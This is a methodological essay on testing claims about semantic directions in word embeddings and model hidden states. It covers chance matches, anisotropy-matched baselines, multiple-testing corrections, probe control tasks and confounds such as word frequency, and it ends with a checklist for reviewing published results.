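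The scales were also likely to overlap because of how researchers chose them. For the first study in *The Measurement of Meaning*, about 200 students named the first adjective that came to mind for each of 40 nouns. Nearly half of the 50 most common answers were judgements of good or bad, so an evaluation factor was almost certain to dominate. The modern survey reduces this problem by taking 20 of its scales from a 1958 study that tried to cover the range of meanings as fully as possible. But Boutyline and Johnston also added 16 scales for social attributes, such as equal–unequal and free–unfree, and several of these have an obviously better end.

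Osgood and his co-authors tested how the choice of scales affected their results. They took 289 pairs of opposites from *Roget's Thesaurus*, had 18 people sort them by similarity of meaning, and removed most of the near-duplicates. Another 100 students rated 20 concepts on the remaining 76 scales. Evaluation, potency and activity appeared again, but even eight factors now explained much less of the variance than the first three had before. The factors accounted for less than 10% of the variance in some scales, including large–small, near–far and wet–dry. The researchers concluded that meaning has many dimensions, three of which are especially prominent. A size scale can therefore contain much information that these three factors do not capture.

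Small overlaps can also add up to a large first component. If every two of n scales have the cosine c, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (n − 1)c)/n

For 32 scales with a cosine of 0.3 between each pair, this is 32%. Any two of the scales would still share only 9% of their variance (0.3²), so most of what one measures would be separate from what the other measures.

### A fairer baseline

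Both studies compare their results with scales that are all at right angles, where each of 32 components would hold 3.1% of the variance. Random directions would give nearly the same result. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a typical size of about 0.018, and the three largest of 32 components would hold about 11% of the variance. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* also uses random directions as the baseline for single cosines, and counts a cosine as higher than the baseline if it is more than twice the typical size.

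This standard is too easy if words vary much more in some directions than in others. If ten of a space's 1,000 dimensions held half of the variance, scales built from randomly chosen pairs of words would lean towards those ten. The typical cosine between two such scales would be about 0.16, five times the 0.03 expected in a space where words vary equally in every direction. Three components would hold about 30% of the variance in 32 such scales, even though none of the scales had any meaning. Using more pairs per scale wouldn't help, because averages of random differences lean towards the same ten dimensions.

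Real models have uneven spaces. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) notes that hidden states crowd into a narrow cone, so a few shared directions can determine their cosines. Subtracting one word's vector from another cancels the part that all words share but leaves the uneven variation around it. Luo and colleagues measured how much this matters for a baseline by comparing their truthfulness direction with random directions. When they drew the random directions from the whole space, the cosines typically differed from zero by 0.014. When they drew them only from the eight components along which the hidden states varied most, the typical difference was 0.34. The typical difference can't exceed 0.35 (1/√8) in eight dimensions, so the truthfulness direction must lie almost entirely within those eight components.

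Two scales at right angles can still have strongly correlated word scores, as size and danger do among the four animals, because the correlation depends on fᵀΣg. The figures of 40% to 55% for token embeddings and 70% for hidden states both come from word scores, so a baseline that assumes no correlation is especially unsuitable for them.

A fairer baseline would build meaningless scales by the same procedure as the real ones. For each of the 32 scales, a program would draw ten random pairs of adjectives about as common as the real seed words, subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and average the differences. It would then compute how much of the variance across all 32 scales three components explain. Repeating this a thousand times would show how much they explain because of the unevenness of the space alone. A stricter version would use the 640 real seed words but pair them at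 random. If those scales overlapped as much as the real ones, the three components would reflect the researchers' choice of adjectives more than the contrasts between opposites. Neither study includes such a test.

Reversing random pairs within a scale, as Luo and colleagues did, would be a poor alternative baseline because the resulting directions often stay close to the original scale or its opposite. In their experiment, a quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with the original direction, so the baseline would keep much of the overlap it is supposed to remove.

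The match between cosines and survey correlations is better evidence than the share of variance. A researcher can test the match by shuffling the names of the scales in one of the two tables, as in representational similarity analysis. Shuffling keeps the amount of overlap the same and changes only which scales overlap. An uneven space can explain why scales overlap, but not why the pairs that overlap most are the ones people also associate.

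## Ruling out chance and confounding

An embedding with 300 axes gives a researcher 300 chances to match a list of word ratings, and countless more if combinations of axes are allowed. Some matches will occur by chance. Others will reflect a real correlation with some property other than the one rated, such as how common the words are.

### How easily 300 dimensions match anything

The correlation between two lists is their cosine after subtracting each list's average. Subtracting the average from 50 numbers leaves 49 dimensions, so unrelated lists of 50 ratings correlate like random directions in 49 dimensions. These correlations average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√49, or 0.14. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution for random directions, which in 49 dimensions is proportional to (1 − r²)²³, where r is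 the correlation. Under this distribution, an unrelated axis has a correlation beyond ±0.4 about 0.4% of the time. Among 300 unrelated axes, there is a 70% chance that at least one does, and the strongest correlation is typically 0.42.

Fitting a direction to the ratings by regression makes the problem worse. A direction in 300 dimensions plus a constant has 301 unknowns, but 50 words give only 50 equations, so an exact solution exists for any ratings unless some of the word vectors are combinations of others. On average, k predictors unrelated to n ratings still explain k/(n − 1) of the variance in those ratings.

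| rated words | standard deviation of a chance correlation | best of 300 unrelated axes | chance correlation after fitting all 300 axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Using fewer predictors lowers the correlation expected by chance, but not always enough. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* describes a direction for agreeableness, fitted to 60 questionnaire items with 14 components as predictors. Its correlation with the data was 0.54, but chance alone would give about √(14/59) = 0.49, and the result was not significant (p = 0.27).

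### Naming the scale first

A small–large scale built from seed words avoids the first problem because there is only one direction to test. With 50 words, an unrelated scale would reach a correlation of 0.4 in the predicted direction only about once in 500 tries.

This protection disappears if researchers try several sets of seed words and keep the best. The best of 20 unrelated scales would typically reach 0.26. Seed sets for the same property produce related scales, so the real inflation is smaller, but published sets can still produce quite different results. Researchers should choose the seeds before looking at the ratings, or report the result for every set they tried.

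Researchers need to test a fitted scale, or an axis they picked because it matched the property of interest, on words they didn't use to fit or pick it. They also shouldn't use those words for smaller decisions, such as how many components to use, because those decisions affect the scale too.

### Shuffled ratings

The simplest control is to assign the ratings to the wrong words at random and repeat the analysis. After B shuffles,

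p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula because it keeps false alarms at the stated rate for any number of shuffles. The number of shuffles affects only the smallest possible p, which is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

A permutation test has to repeat every step that used the ratings each time it shuffles them. Suppose the best of 300 axes has a correlation of 0.45 with the ratings of 50 words. Picking the best axis again after every shuffle gives the correct p-value, about 0.27. Testing only the original axis after every shuffle gives about 0.001.

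### Random directions with the space's own variance

Shuffling tests whether the embedding is related to the ratings at all. It can't show that a particular scale is special, because many other directions might match the ratings equally well.

Suppose that one component holds 20% of the variance, the other 299 share the rest equally, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the large component and none with the others. Random directions drawn with the space's own variance lean heavily towards the large component, so their correlation with the ratings is typically nearly 0.5, ignoring the sign. A size scale with a correlation of 0.45 would pass the shuffling test but do no better than these meaningless directions. Comparing it with random directions that ignore the variance would hide this problem, because their correlations are typically below 0.2. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*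 (2026) similarly argues that high-variance directions can exaggerate or mask a real association in cosine-based tests of bias.

To draw a suitable direction, a program finds a matrix L for which LLᵀ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, then multiplies L by a list of random normal numbers.

Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, used the same idea to test claims about the shape of the whole space. One statistic estimates how many dimensions the words occupy locally, based on each word's distances to its 20 nearest neighbours. For samples of 2,000 words from GloVe and word2vec, the estimate was 26 to 27, far below the 300 available. But artificial clouds of points with the same covariance gave estimates of only 61 to 71, although they filled all 300 dimensions. Much of the shortfall from 300 therefore came from the estimator and the uneven variance.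 The rest was real and mostly disappeared when Quigley retrained embeddings on text with the words in random order.

Beating this baseline doesn't prove that meaning is responsible. On a measure of how much neighbouring words share their neighbours, skip-gram also scored above its artificial clouds. Retraining it on shuffled text reproduced 91% of the excess. The cause was different, though, because in the retrained model a few words became neighbours of very many others.

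### Scales from unrelated word pairs

The difference between the vectors of two randomly chosen words has a covariance matrix twice that of the word vectors, so it varies most in the same directions as they do. Differences between unrelated words therefore provide a similar baseline without matrix algebra, and they preserve clusters that a normal distribution lacks.

To test a size scale, a program can build a thousand scales from randomly drawn adjectives, as in the baseline for overlapping scales, and correlate each scale's scores with the size ratings. The real scale should correlate more strongly with the ratings than at least 95% of the random scales do.

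The reverse test compares the real scale with ratings it should not match. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) built directions for moral, grammatical and economic value in language models. They tested these directions against Grand and colleagues' ratings of animals by size, states by temperature and types of weather by wetness, and found no significant correlations.

### Correcting for many tests

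With 50 words, a single correlation is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 0.28 in size. Testing 300 unrelated axes at that level produces about 15 false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to 0.51.

A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those reported. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by m, and accepts every result up to and including that one.

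In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple tests, the standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after this experiment, reproduces the mistake with a version of BERT with random weights. Some of the model's components had nominally significant correlations with whether a film review was positive.

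A correlation can be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and still be small. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2019) uses a main list of 3,623 words. With that many words, a correlation of 0.07 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 300 tests but explain only 0.5% of the variance.

### Control tasks for trained probes

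A probe is a model trained to predict a property from vectors. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe's accuracy depends on memorising words. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 labels, from its ELMo vector. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

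| probe | part of speech | random labels | selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could have memorised most of the answers. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than its first, but higher selectivity (31.4).

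Testing on new words usually makes a control task unnecessary for ordinary word embeddings, because each word has one vector and no probe can predict a random label for a word it has never seen. Control tasks are useful when the same words occur in both the training and the test data, as they do in running text.

For numerical properties, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) permutes the target values ten times and reports how much lower the probe's error is on the real values than on the permuted ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks because its probe reached 74% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look the least selective, although other tests suggested the opposite. Good accuracy on random labels may partly reflect how easily the vectors identify individual words, not only the probe's capacity to memorise. *Understanding AI from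 the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as a check on probes.

Another baseline is the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that probes for sentiment did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but did not do significantly better on any layer than they did on 100 randomised copies of the network. Much of what the method finds comes from the input text, as with autoencoders trained on random networks.

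### Word frequency

Researchers can shuffle the words in the training text and train the embedding again. Each word keeps its frequency but loses its original contexts, so any pattern that remains can't come from meaning.

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested gender bias scores on five shuffled copies of English Wikipedia. Each word's score was its average cosine with eight female words minus its average cosine with eight male words. In the shuffled text, frequent words still scored as male with both GloVe and skip-gram, and rare words scored as female with GloVe. This is probably because embeddings encode frequency as well as meaning, and the male seed words are more common ("he" occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" 3.5 million). A score computed directly from pointwise mutual information showed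 no clear dependence on frequency.

The seeds' frequencies may explain part of a finding in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022). They found that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words are closer to men than to women, and interpret this as direct evidence that everyday English treats men as the default. We can't tell from the 77% figure alone how much of it comes from the seeds' frequencies.

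### A scale that measured how rare names were

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures whether pleasant words are closer to one group's names, and unpleasant words closer to another's. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, used it to estimate anti-Black bias in tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained one word2vec model on tweets from all areas, continued its training on 500,000 tweets from each area separately, and averaged the scores over five repetitions. They compared the scores with five other measures. The table gives standardised regression coefficients; those in the first column are ordinary correlations.

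| | no controls | controlling for region, income, education and population | controlling for the frequency of Black names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All the coefficients in the first two columns are significant, but none are in the last column, which controls for distinctively Black names' share of all the names' occurrences. These names are rare where few Black people live. Embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words, and unpleasant words are rarer than pleasant ones, so the names look unpleasant regardless of what people write about them.

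Even before this control, areas with more racial resentment had less measured bias, the opposite of what a valid measure should show.

van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all five links. The evidence is convincing for implicit bias, where the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It is weaker for segregation, where the coefficient is −0.12 with either set of controls but significant with only one. Losing significance is not the same as falling to zero.

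### Part of speech and pleasantness

A difference in grammar can also look like a difference in meaning. Caliskan and colleagues found that the words most associated with men were typically verbs, such as "fight", while those most associated with women were typically adjectives and adverbs. If a list of words for one activity contains more verbs than a list for another, the lists can score differently on a gender scale for that reason alone. Comparing only words of the same part of speech avoids this.

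Pleasantness is a harder confound to avoid because so many properties have a better and a worse end. Rozado projected 3,623 words labelled positive or negative onto scales for social groups in seven embeddings. On the scales for age, looks and class, positive words consistently fell towards the young, good-looking and wealthy ends. These scales therefore share a good–bad component, and a pleasant word can score as young, beautiful and rich even if it has little to do with age, looks or wealth.

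*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* fits directions in GloVe to ratings of pleasantness and dominance. Across 27 emotions, scores on the two directions correlated at 0.96, so only 8% of the variance in dominance is independent of pleasantness. After subtracting the part of dominance that pleasantness predicts, anger scored 0.06 and fear −0.04. This makes sense, since angry people feel more in control than frightened ones. But a study that used the original dominance scores would mostly be measuring pleasantness.

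### Partial correlation and matched words

A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related once a third is held constant. Let r be the correlation between a scale and the ratings, s the scale's correlation with the possible confound, and t the ratings' correlation with it. The partial correlation is

(r − st) / √((1 − s²)(1 − t²))

Suppose a scale correlates at 0.40 with size ratings and at 0.60 with log word frequency, and the ratings correlate at 0.55 with log frequency. Controlling for frequency, the partial correlation between the scale and the ratings is 0.07/0.67, or about 0.10, so frequency accounts for most of the match. If the ratings correlated with frequency at only 0.10, the partial correlation would be 0.43. A scale can therefore contain a lot of frequency information and still measure size. The same formula works for pleasantness, using published ratings.

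Partial correlation removes only linear relationships, and it removes them incompletely when the confound is badly measured. Partial correlation can also remove too much. If people write more about large animals because they are large, controlling for word frequency discards part of what the scale correctly measures.

Matching avoids assuming a linear relationship. A researcher chooses pairs of words that are equally common, equally pleasant and the same part of speech, but name things of different sizes, then counts how often the word for the larger thing scores higher. If there are too few such pairs, shuffling the ratings only among words of similar frequency has much the same effect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this idea to test whether probes detect only a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. Its control shuffles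 the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, so they detect more than position.

Cho and colleagues matched their test sentences by taking 17 sentences about good and bad deeds and writing four versions of each, with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated across the resulting 68 sentences (a correlation of 0.05), but the ratings by the language model Qwen2.5 7B had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77. Since morality and grammar were almost unrelated in the sentences, the correlation in the model's ratings must come from the model.

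### The case of brain-grounded axes

In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, Andric (2025) looked for meaningful directions in brain activity instead of text. The data were magnetic recordings of brain activity in 12 people listening to 60 stories. Andric used three features of the words to predict patterns of synchrony between sensors with a regression: how much a GPT model's embedding changed, the logarithm of word frequency, and part of speech. Andric then averaged the predicted patterns for each word and used independent component analysis to find 20 axes.

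Andric tested 60 pairings of an axis with a list of word ratings, such as concreteness or pleasantness. After correction for the false discovery rate, 25 remained significant. Andric compares this with the 3 expected by chance, but that figure applies to 60 uncorrected tests. At a 5% false discovery rate, only one or two of the 25 should be false positives, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. However, the effects are small. The strongest correlation with concreteness was −0.13, which explains less than 2% of the variance.

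Confounding is a bigger problem than chance. Axis 15 correlated significantly with pleasantness and excitement, but much more strongly with log frequency (0.51). When Andric rebuilt the axes without the frequency data, the alignment of axis 15 fell to 0.19. Andric therefore treats axis 15 as supplied by the input data rather than emerging from brain activity.

On axis 2, living and non-living things differed by 0.53 standard deviations after controlling for frequency, word length and predictability, and by 0.70 in a comparison of matched words. On axis 15, the difference after the same controls was only 0.13 and not significant.

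But these controls did not include part of speech, which was also used to build the axes. Rebuilding the axes from frequency and part of speech alone gave nearly the same four main axes, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95. Andric presents this as evidence that the axes don't simply copy the GPT model. It also means that the frequency and part of speech of the words, and of those just before them, are enough to produce most of what the axes contain.

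### A checklist for published claims

1. Count everything the researchers tried, including axes, seed words, layers and embeddings. The correction should cover all of it.
2. Find out whether they chose the scale before seeing the ratings. If not, only its score on new words counts.
3. Look at the number of words. With 50, a correlation below about 0.3 could easily be luck.
4. Identify the baseline. Beating random guessing or evenly spread directions is easy, so look for scales built in the same way from unrelated words.
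5. Look for results that control for word frequency, part of speech and pleasantness, or that use matched words.
6. Check whether the scale also matches properties it should have nothing to do with.
7. Find out whether the property, or something close to it, was already in the data used to build the scale.
8. Square the correlation to see how much of the variation it explains. A tiny p-value may only mean that there were many words.
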